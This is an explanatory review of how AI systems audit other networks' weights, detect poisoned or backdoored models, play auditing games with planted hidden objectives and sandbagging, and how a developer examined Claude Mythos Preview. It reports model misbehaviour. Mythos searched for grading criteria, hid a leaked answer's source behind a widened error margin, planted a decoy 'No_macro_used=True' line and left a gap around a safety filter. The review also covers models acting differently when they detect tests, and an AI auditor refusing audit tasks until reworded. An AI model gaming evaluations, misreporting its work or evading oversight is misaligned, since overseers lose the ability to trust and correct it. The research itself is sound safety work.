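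A person can see a game's layout in a network's weights by squaring each cell's 32 weights, adding them, taking the square root and colouring the cell by the result. Goedecke did this in three lines of Python in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026). In the resulting heatmaps, Breakout's paddle is a row at the bottom and Pac-Man's corridors form a maze. Goedecke argues that a good human researcher could have done everything in the MIT report. That is probably right, but an AI that does a competent researcher's routine work could still be useful to an overseer with thousands of networks to inspect.

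Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine fixed holes, and the player walks to one and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. In an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

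In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra correctly described a player moving down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. But it never worked out that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time. The last game is a shooter in which the player never leaves the middle row. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because their weights were strong even though the player never moves up or down.

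Astra recovered the layout of the games but missed most of their mechanics, which Goworek and colleagues say an audit would need to catch. The test is slightly unfair, because a game-playing network computes only which action to take, so its weights may contain nothing about who fires the bullets. But a good Whac-A-Mole network chooses "do nothing" when it reaches a mole, and an AI that had followed the weights through to the output could have noticed that.

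### Networks that an AI wrote

Astra can also write a network that plays Breakout, given the game's rules and code. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of such a network and asked each for a Python program that plays the same way. Both could calculate with the weights but were told not to run the network. They finished in about four and six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

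The network was easy to read because Astra had designed it as a program. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the version from MIT are nonzero. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four compute where it will reach the bottom row, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network does not use information about the bricks. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and nobody decided what its neurons should do.

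Some tasks have no short program to find. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, the networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same design gets 97%. The perfect match on Breakout is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could read a network that has learned to recognise images or continue text.

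### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that an AI could audit models without running them, and Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million weights. They poisoned one model so that it writes gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. Astra received that model and a clean one as text files and had to identify the poisoned one. It could open the files but not run code.

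When the researchers mixed the poison in throughout training, Astra identified the right model in 10 of 10 runs. It noticed that a few special tokens, which almost never occur in normal text, had weights that training had changed in one model but not in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but their weights more likely changed because the tokens appeared in the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra had relied on a side effect of this particular attack and explained it wrongly.

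When the researchers instead poisoned the clean model with extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 17% of the time. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

Another test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Astra had to distinguish harmless adapters, such as one that made the model talk as if to a child, from harmful ones that made the model lie or run a scam. It was right in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they were not, because they reused the same four adapters. When the harmful adapter took effect only after a keyword, Astra scored 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort, which is no better than chance.

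In these runs, Astra never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. It was also told that exactly one of the two candidates was bad, and it had a harmless one for comparison. An overseer examining a new model usually has neither advantage.

### Clinical networks and a calculator

Astra might fail to read larger networks because it cannot do enough arithmetic without tools. Liu and Yang tested this in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), using networks that predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. They trained the networks on simulated patients, each described by facts such as age and by invented laboratory values that medical knowledge cannot help interpret. In some networks, the risk rises once one laboratory value passes 6. In others, it rises only when two values are both high, and others have neither relationship.

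Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduces its predictions. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half its strength in the network:

| What Astra had | Weights in the network | Relationships recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| Weights as text, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
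| Weights as text, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 |
| Calculator with weights and predictions | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

Working without tools on a network with 3,457 weights, Astra wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the prediction changes around one typical patient, aged 60 with every laboratory value at 5. Those slopes were correct, but slopes at one point cannot show that risk rises only when two values are both high. Astra's estimates of the strength of that relationship ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true value.

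The calculator was a tool that ran short programs. One version held the weights and could also run the network, while the other only returned the network's predictions for inputs that Astra chose. Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs with a calculator. In 21 runs on networks with no such relationship, it never reported one. Having the weights as well as the predictions made no measurable difference.

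Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that were missing many deaths among women farmers over 65. The network underestimated these patients' odds of dying by a factor of about five. Using the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it had no access to the weights. A simple search program found the group in under a second, though it placed the age limit at 70 instead of 65. But Liu and Yang wrote that program knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search.

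The wording of the prompt also mattered. Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it had no tools and only a one-sentence general instruction. It wrote, for example, that nobody can call a group's risk distorted without a reference for comparison. The refusals stopped after Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose sensible assumptions and continue. An overseer could easily have mistaken the refusals for a lack of ability.

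The finding that access to the weights adds nothing probably depends on the kind of network. These networks have at most 20 inputs, and the planted relationships affect many patients, so changing a few values and watching the prediction soon reveals them. Jane Street's hash network outputs 0 for nearly every text, so watching its output would reveal almost nothing. Liu and Yang tested only small networks trained on simulated data, usually with three runs per condition, and they warn that the results may not hold for problems of unknown form. They also cite a study of radiotherapy-planning networks in which an AI with no tools and a limited number of queries did worse than one that read the weights.

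### Trusting the AI that reads

An AI can read some of a network's weights correctly and still give them the wrong meaning. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 no tools and the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 in each. One classifier sorted satellite photographs into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 decided, with 70% confidence, that the classifier sorted pictures of animals. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees.

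Ahmed changed the order of the outputs of another classifier, which had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of vehicles and animals. Opus 5.5 still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it called automobile and truck deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, but the errors are like those of the vault's human simulator, which gives the answer a person would expect instead of what the network computed.

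An accurate reading of a network's weights can also mislead. On clinical networks with no planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. The networks did contain these relationships, and Astra reported their sizes correctly, but they were accidents of training, not facts about the simulated patients.

Overseers already depend on AI in this way. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes investigators who used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts left by other AI agents but doubted whether its answers were truthful. In the Alan Turing Institute's replication, models from the two families under test wrote most of the code, and nobody independent has reviewed it. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI specifically to answer questions about another model, such as whether it has an aim it would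 not disclose. This assistant would turn each question into a test and produce data that meets the test, in a way people can "justifiably trust".

The demand for evidence is sensible because an overseer can check many of the AI's answers by running the network, without repeating the AI's reasoning. Goworek and colleagues could compare the Breakout programs with the network in thousands of states, regardless of how Astra and Opus 5.5 had arrived at the programs. If an AI reports that a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour, one run may be enough to confirm it.

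When an AI examines a model's weights and reports that nothing is wrong, its report is much harder to check than a report of a flaw, since the overseer would have to run inputs that the AI had not thought of. The overseer could test the AI on models with planted flaws, but this only shows how well it finds similar flaws when it is trying. A misaligned AI could pass the test and later hide a real danger. Delegation therefore saves overseers a great deal of work in finding problems, but they can accept that a model has none only if they trust the AI that examined it.

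### Weight reading on the four questions

Reading a network's weights is a poor way to find out what it does with one input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights. When the model had to calculate a whole block of layers in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach without using that block's weights. It reached 99% only when the researchers split the calculation into five steps and had ordinary code do the rest, though ordinary code could have run the whole network exactly.

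The Breakout programs are about as good as an overseer could want for inputs that nobody has run, because their explicit rules apply to any state of the game. Astra's formulas for the clinical networks also apply to new patients, and with the calculator they accounted for 88% to 98% of the variation in the predictions. But Astra needed many runs to find the formulas, and they could miss a rare exception.

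Astra did worst at changing a network's behaviour, which requires the network's weights. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the risk score of the women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. Without tools, it added 0.8 to every patient's score, because this minimises the largest error. With the calculator and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's score by about 1.5 but shifted other patients' scores by 0.2 on average. A script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better. In Marasini and colleagues' tests, the Claude models were also close to guessing at which edits were impossible and which were only difficult.

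Kabra and colleagues come closest to searching for a harmful tendency without knowing what sets it off. They trained their model only on networks with harmless faults, then tested it on networks with hidden triggers. At one setting it flagged 94% of the networks with a standard type of trigger, but also 20% of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had such a trigger, only about one warning in 22 would be correct. The model responds to statistical traces that triggers tend to leave in the weights, and it did worse on triggers that take a different route through the network. An overseer could use a warning to decide which network to investigate further, but couldn't learn from it what the trigger is or what harm it would cause.

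## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted behaviour

To measure how well auditors find hidden flaws, researchers need models whose flaws are already known. In experiments called auditing games, one team trains a flaw or hidden aim into a language model, and other people or AI systems try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers can score the auditors' answers, and by varying access to the weights and training data, they can estimate how much each helps. Unlike an overseer of a new model, however, the auditors know that there is something to find.

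### What the main white-box tools do

Auditors with white-box access rely mainly on three tools:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from one layer | A score for one property, such as whether a statement is false |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from one layer | A short list of active features, each with a label |
| Steering | A direction to add to the activations | The text that the altered model writes |

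A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. A statement that produced activations of 4 and 1 would get a total of 7, and one that produced activations of 1 and 2 would get 0. With a threshold of 3, the probe might classify the first statement as false and the second as true. Researchers fit the weights on examples they have already labelled, so a probe may fail on cases unlike those examples.

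A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rebuilds a layer's activations by combining a few patterns, called features, from a large set. If one feature is the pattern (1, 0, 2) and another is (0, 1, 1), the activations (3, 2, 8) are three times the first plus two times the second. Another AI usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

To steer a model, researchers often take its average activations on one set of prompts, such as prompts with honest answers, and subtract its average on a contrasting set, such as prompts with dishonest answers. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it runs and see how its answers change.

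An auditor has to choose a property before using a probe or this kind of steering, but not before using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is therefore better suited to finding a tendency nobody suspects, though the auditor still has to notice which of its many features matter.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It wrote whatever it predicted these networks would rate highly, whether or not users wanted it. They also trained it to conceal this aim. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often.

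Four teams investigated the model. Three could use its weights and search its training data, and all three found the planted aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the aim. Because that team had neither the weights nor the data, its failure does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

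AI agents can play the auditing game repeatedly because each run can start without knowledge of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the game to agents that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent found the planted aim in 13% of attempts, and agents often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick the right answer out of ten.

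Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, so the weights and the training data both seem to have helped. The data were unusually informative, though, because Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the flaws of reward models partly through documents that described them. An auditor who searched for the right topic could read about those flaws. Nobody writes such documents about an aim that arises by accident. Auditors might still learn from the training data how such an aim arose, for example if raters had rewarded flattery, but they would have to infer it from many ordinary examples.

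The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too optimistic for a new model.

### AuditBench

A game with one model cannot show whether a tool works on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include withholding information from users who might harm animals, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

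Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. In their online summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents initially confessed when asked at a rate of about 51%, and models trained on conversations at a rate of about 9%. They then trained all the models to keep their behaviour secret. Some only imitated answers that didn't reveal it, while others were also penalised for confessing, which cut the two rates to about 2% and 1%.

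The auditor was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates across all 56 models:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
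| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and invented user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no sign that it is in a chat. The model can also write the user's next message, or continue an answer whose opening words the agent has chosen. The helper was another AI that wrote many varied prompts, ran the model on all of them and returned the results. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

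These tools are black-box, but they extract some training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. The agent then compared the model's answers to different kinds of user and, on one version of the model, found the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

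Whether white-box tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% with or without) |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
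| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The figure of 46.9% is an average over five tools, one of which, steering towards honesty, scored about 11 points below chat alone on those models. The other four must therefore have averaged about 51%. This kind of steering often produced admissions of faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Even in this most favourable group, the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, such as text completion with a helper, which reached 86.6%.

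A white-box tool can point to the right subject, but that does not always lead the agent to the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 attempts on one version of a model that opposed AI regulation. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in eight. On the model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not think of the right hypothesis.

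Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. They suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so its low scores with white-box tools may partly reflect its own limits. AuditBench shows that few of these tools helped this auditor, which is probably not enough evidence to conclude that access to activations is of little use to overseers.

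### When the model's answers give little away

Black-box tools did well in AuditBench because the models' outputs contained clues. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* found that methods using only outputs mostly failed to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. One team trained some models to underperform and others as decoys, and another team tried ten ways of telling them apart. Probes and sparse autoencoders were more promising but error-prone. Further training on the test task restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved the decoys, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

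In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied how much a model's own explanations reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In their example, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned a confident but false one, such as that the decision depended on the user's authorisation. An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

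When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved the auditor's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues concluded that this was because most of the tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input, while gradients were better at showing which facts affected the decision.

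This suggests that white-box access helps most when the model's words are uninformative or misleading, which is also when an overseer has most reason to worry. But a gain of three to five points is small, and the auditor had to choose among only ten facts, while an overseer looking for deception doesn't start with such a list.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

All of these results depend on flaws that researchers planted, and flaws that arise on their own may be easier or harder to find.

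Some planted behaviours are too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each trained further on a narrow subject such as false advice about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on random web text and subtracted the original's activations from the new model's. For the baking model, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added this difference to the baking model's activations while it answered a request for a joke, it wrote about how to bake a cake instead.

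An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with the model and its original version. An agent without it identified the subject for only 39%, even with up to 50 exchanges. Minder and colleagues think narrow training causes the traces because every example shares a subject, so the model learns to favour that subject all the time. They found few or no traces after the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The traces mostly disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the narrow training data, though some models then learned the false facts less well.

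In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method matters even when a planted behaviour is equally strong. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism". The team planted three harmless behaviours: treating false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models showed it about equally often. They also trained new models, called students, to imitate the original models' outputs.

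One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator identified the right habit in 41.1% of cases for the original models but only 16.3% for their students. Adding the habit during one of a model's normal training stages, a more realistic method, also tended to make it harder to find. Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable way to hide the habit than Minder and colleagues had suggested. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the habit clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

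These results suggest that auditors' success on planted behaviours is often inflated, but some planted behaviours may be unusually hard to find. AuditBench's models were trained to keep a specific secret, unlike a model with an accidental bias. The AI Security Institute says a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which might make it easier to catch than the models in its game. That would help only if an overseer could read some of the reasoning, either in the model's text or through a tool that interprets its activations.

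In response to the criticism that these experiments are artificial, Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in a simple setting are still informative, because a method that performs poorly there is unlikely to solve the harder, real problem. This argument is persuasive if the simple setting is easier in every way that matters, but planting a behaviour can damage a model and make some tools work worse.

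Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found such damage in 80 of the *Pando* models. The models' written reasoning looked much less natural than the original model's, and their general conversation was somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of copying a target answer. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so some of its failures in *Pando* may have come from how the researchers built the models. This evidence is only a correlation, and it concerns one tool.

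Wang and colleagues also audited 163 medical models in which they had planted biases. Some models chose rheumatoid arthritis more often when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers, questioned the model and could request the output of a white-box tool. On the racial bias, steering towards honesty, a sparse autoencoder and a refined version of the logit lens all helped. On the age bias, steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a 1-to-5 scale. So a tool that looks useful on one behaviour may mislead an auditor on another, even when researchers plant both in the same base model.

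More realistic models were not consistently harder or easier to audit. The refined logit lens revealed more about models with the racial bias when they kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about models with the gender bias when they kept more of their conversational ability. The best predictor of auditors' success by questioning alone was how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

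An overseer therefore cannot assume that a success rate on planted behaviours applies to natural ones, or even tell whether it is likely to be too high or too low. Comparisons between tools are more useful if they hold across many behaviours and training methods, as Szablewski et al. and Sheshadri et al. also recommend, but few do so far.

### Biases that nobody planted

Auditors can avoid the problem by studying models with no planted behaviour, but then they have no known answer to check their findings against. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for gender and racial bias in models that predict credit risk, court verdicts, university admissions and medical diagnoses.

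The usual black-box test of a credit-risk model changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the predictions. Cyberey and colleagues instead left the gender unstated and found a direction in the activations that separates feminine from masculine language. They removed the applicant profile's existing component along that direction, then steered the model in steps from masculine to feminine. The slope of the predictions across these steps measures how much the model depends on its internal representation of gender.

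They also ran a second black-box test, in which the profile contained a first name but no stated gender. The table gives the results in percentage points when the names belong almost exclusively to women or to men. A negative number means that the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women:

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
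| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The steering scores are slopes and the others are differences between groups, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. But for Llama, the first test found almost no bias, while steering and the test using names both found a clear one. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the first test got the direction of the bias wrong, if the other two are right. Steering found a real dependence that an obvious black-box test missed, and a better black-box test then confirmed it.

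The results on court verdicts are harder to interpret. The legal model Saul-7B judged defendants by a sample of their speech. Steering it towards its representation of Black speakers raised convictions, with a score of about 20 points. A steering direction from different data scored less than 5, and when the defendant's race was stated, convictions were about 15 points less likely for Black defendants than for white ones. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the two steering scores differ because the directions came from different layers and had different scales. Without an answer key or a confirming test like the one with names, an overseer cannot tell how biased this model would be in use.

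### Auditing games on the four questions

The auditors in these games constantly ran the models to check their ideas. Steering a model gives less certain evidence than an ordinary run, because it changes the model the auditor is studying. If a steered model confesses to a behaviour, the auditor has to check whether the unaltered model behaves that way.

*Pando* comes closest to measuring how well auditors can predict a model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen. The best white-box tools improved these predictions slightly. In most other auditing games, auditors only had to name the behaviour, and someone can correctly say that a model favours Russia's interests without knowing in which conversations it will do so.

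The game with the hidden aim shows that an auditor can identify a behaviour without finding its cause. An auditor who noticed only that the model recommended bottled water could train it to stop, but the model would still try to please flawed reward models in other ways. Steering can test whether a decision depends on an internal representation of gender, but Cyberey and colleagues note that steering does not identify the words in a profile that caused the decision.

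Auditing games are the most direct test of whether overseers can find a harmful tendency they had not thought of, and they can be used to estimate how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result would reduce that chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result would reduce the chance only to about 8%. Both reductions would be smaller if natural behaviours were harder to find than planted ones. AuditBench's agent also had ten guesses per attempt, so an overseer who followed the same procedure would have up to ten suspicions to check for every model, including those with no hidden behaviour.

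## Developers who examine their own models before release

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, who knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, a developer preparing to release a model does not know whether there is anything to find. But it has more material to examine than any other overseer, including the weights, the training data, saved versions of the model from throughout training, and transcripts from employees who already use the model at work. Developers publish some of what they find in system cards, the long reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 30 pages on what researchers saw inside the model.

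### What Anthropic saw inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They picked out features for concepts that worried them, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. A program flagged any transcript in which one of these features reached a level seen in only about 1% of reference transcripts. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those with a harmless explanation, such as the model only reading about deception. People then read the most worrying ones.

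In one of these transcripts, the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while it searched. In another, the model had instructions to delete some files but no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. Anyone who read these transcripts could have seen what the model did, so the activations were useful mainly for finding them among a very large number of transcripts. The labels need some caution, since an active feature labelled "guilt" does not establish that the model felt guilty.

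Activations were more informative about whether the model had done something on purpose. In one session, it had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". That phrase comes from the model's written reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught the cover-up without any white-box tool, but the text alone would not have shown whether the search was accidental.

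The tools sometimes supported different interpretations of the same behaviour. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model agreed with the block but left a gap where the user could add the permission later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, the activation verbaliser, described the model as thinking that leaving the choice to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. That is plausible, but someone using only one of the tools might have called the model deceptive based on the features or well-meaning based on the verbaliser.

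*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verbaliser works. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The descriptions are readable, although training does not require them to be readable or true, and tests show that they become more informative as training goes on. Anthropic warns that they may include invented details, and trusts a theme only if it appears repeatedly.

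The verbaliser also described reasoning that the model never wrote down. The model was told to do a task without macros (small automated scripts) but used them anyway, and it put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code, where the line had no function. The verbaliser described the line as a signal meant for "potential checkers", which the model's own text did not mention. Anthropic did not test whether this unspoken reasoning caused the model to write the line.

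### What a run shows if the model recognises a test

Replaying an input that looks like a test shows an overseer only what the model does when it may have recognised a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, writes a model's behaviour as π(*a* | *x*, *r*), the probability of action *a* given the input *x* and the setting *r*, which is either evaluation or real use. Testers see *x* and *a*, but only when *r* is evaluation. No amount of testing could therefore distinguish two models that behave identically in every test but differently in real use.

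Santos-Grueiro also proves that the gap between the two kinds of behaviour is limited by how much information about the setting reaches the activations that drive the decision. If those activations carried none, the model would behave the same way in both settings. An overseer with white-box access can look for that information, whereas a black-box tester must rely on the model mentioning it.

Anthropic looked for it in Mythos Preview by having an AI auditor put the model through a large number of invented situations. Researchers removed the transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbaliser to the token just before each of the model's replies. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, gives the full breakdown:

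| Where signs of awareness appeared | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| The model's text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Nowhere | 83.0% |

In most cases that researchers could classify, the model gave no outward sign. In one case, it politely refused to help buy enriched uranium on a fictional black market, citing the dangers of nuclear weapons, while the verbaliser's output described a "safety evaluation context".

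The table also suggests that the verbaliser misses many cases of awareness. The model's text mentioned a test in 1.1% of replies, but the verbaliser detected awareness in only about a quarter of these, or 0.3% of all replies. This comparison may overstate how much the verbaliser misses, because it read a single token and the model may have become suspicious later in its reply. Even so, the true rate of unspoken awareness could be well above 6.5%.

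As a control, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of employees using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 replies showed signs of awareness of being tested. This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser reports such awareness regardless of the transcript, but ordinary programming is very different from a request for uranium, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common when real stakes are high. Awareness was most frequent in the situations where overseers most want a natural reaction, such as when the model faced shutdown or had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes setting. The model did not behave noticeably better or worse in these situations than in others.

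Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company had an AI investigator read each of the model's transcripts with the help of white-box tools, and an AI judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the previous model in the series.

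cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the choices, or by how much. The direction matters a great deal. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise grant, so its results would be too flattering. Or it might play along because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which would make the results too harsh. An overseer who knows only the 43% cannot tell which way to correct them.

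### Making a model less aware of the test

Developers can try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by weakening that awareness and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers steered the activations at every layer away from a direction that separates prompts in which an agent realises it is being tested from similar prompts in which it does not. They did the same with a direction for being monitored and another for behaving differently when observed. To check that the changes did not come from steering in general, they also used directions with irrelevant content, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

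The steered model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. It deceived users slightly more, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering had little effect on whether the model sought power or tried to avoid shutdown. Even when steered, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

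These results suggest that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better than it was, at least on misuse. But the researchers could push the activations by only about a tenth of their typical size, because stronger pushes began to produce strange text. The model may therefore have kept some awareness of being tested, even when it no longer mentioned tests. Prompts about tests and prompts about dangerous situations may also have a lot in common, so pushing a model away from "this is a test" might make it less cautious. The comparison to trains would not reveal this, because trains have nothing to do with safety.

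Santos-Grueiro found similar ambiguities when he trained small open models not to use cues about their setting. The training reduced bad behaviour that depended on such cues without making the models less useful. But models with a planted trigger for writing insecure code stopped writing it even though a probe could still read the cue from their activations. Training can therefore suppress a behaviour without erasing the information behind it. More training sometimes brought the behaviour back. A probe's failure to find the cue doesn't prove that the cue is gone either, because a different probe might find it.

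In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic tried to reduce evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognises tests to make a better test.

### The J-lens

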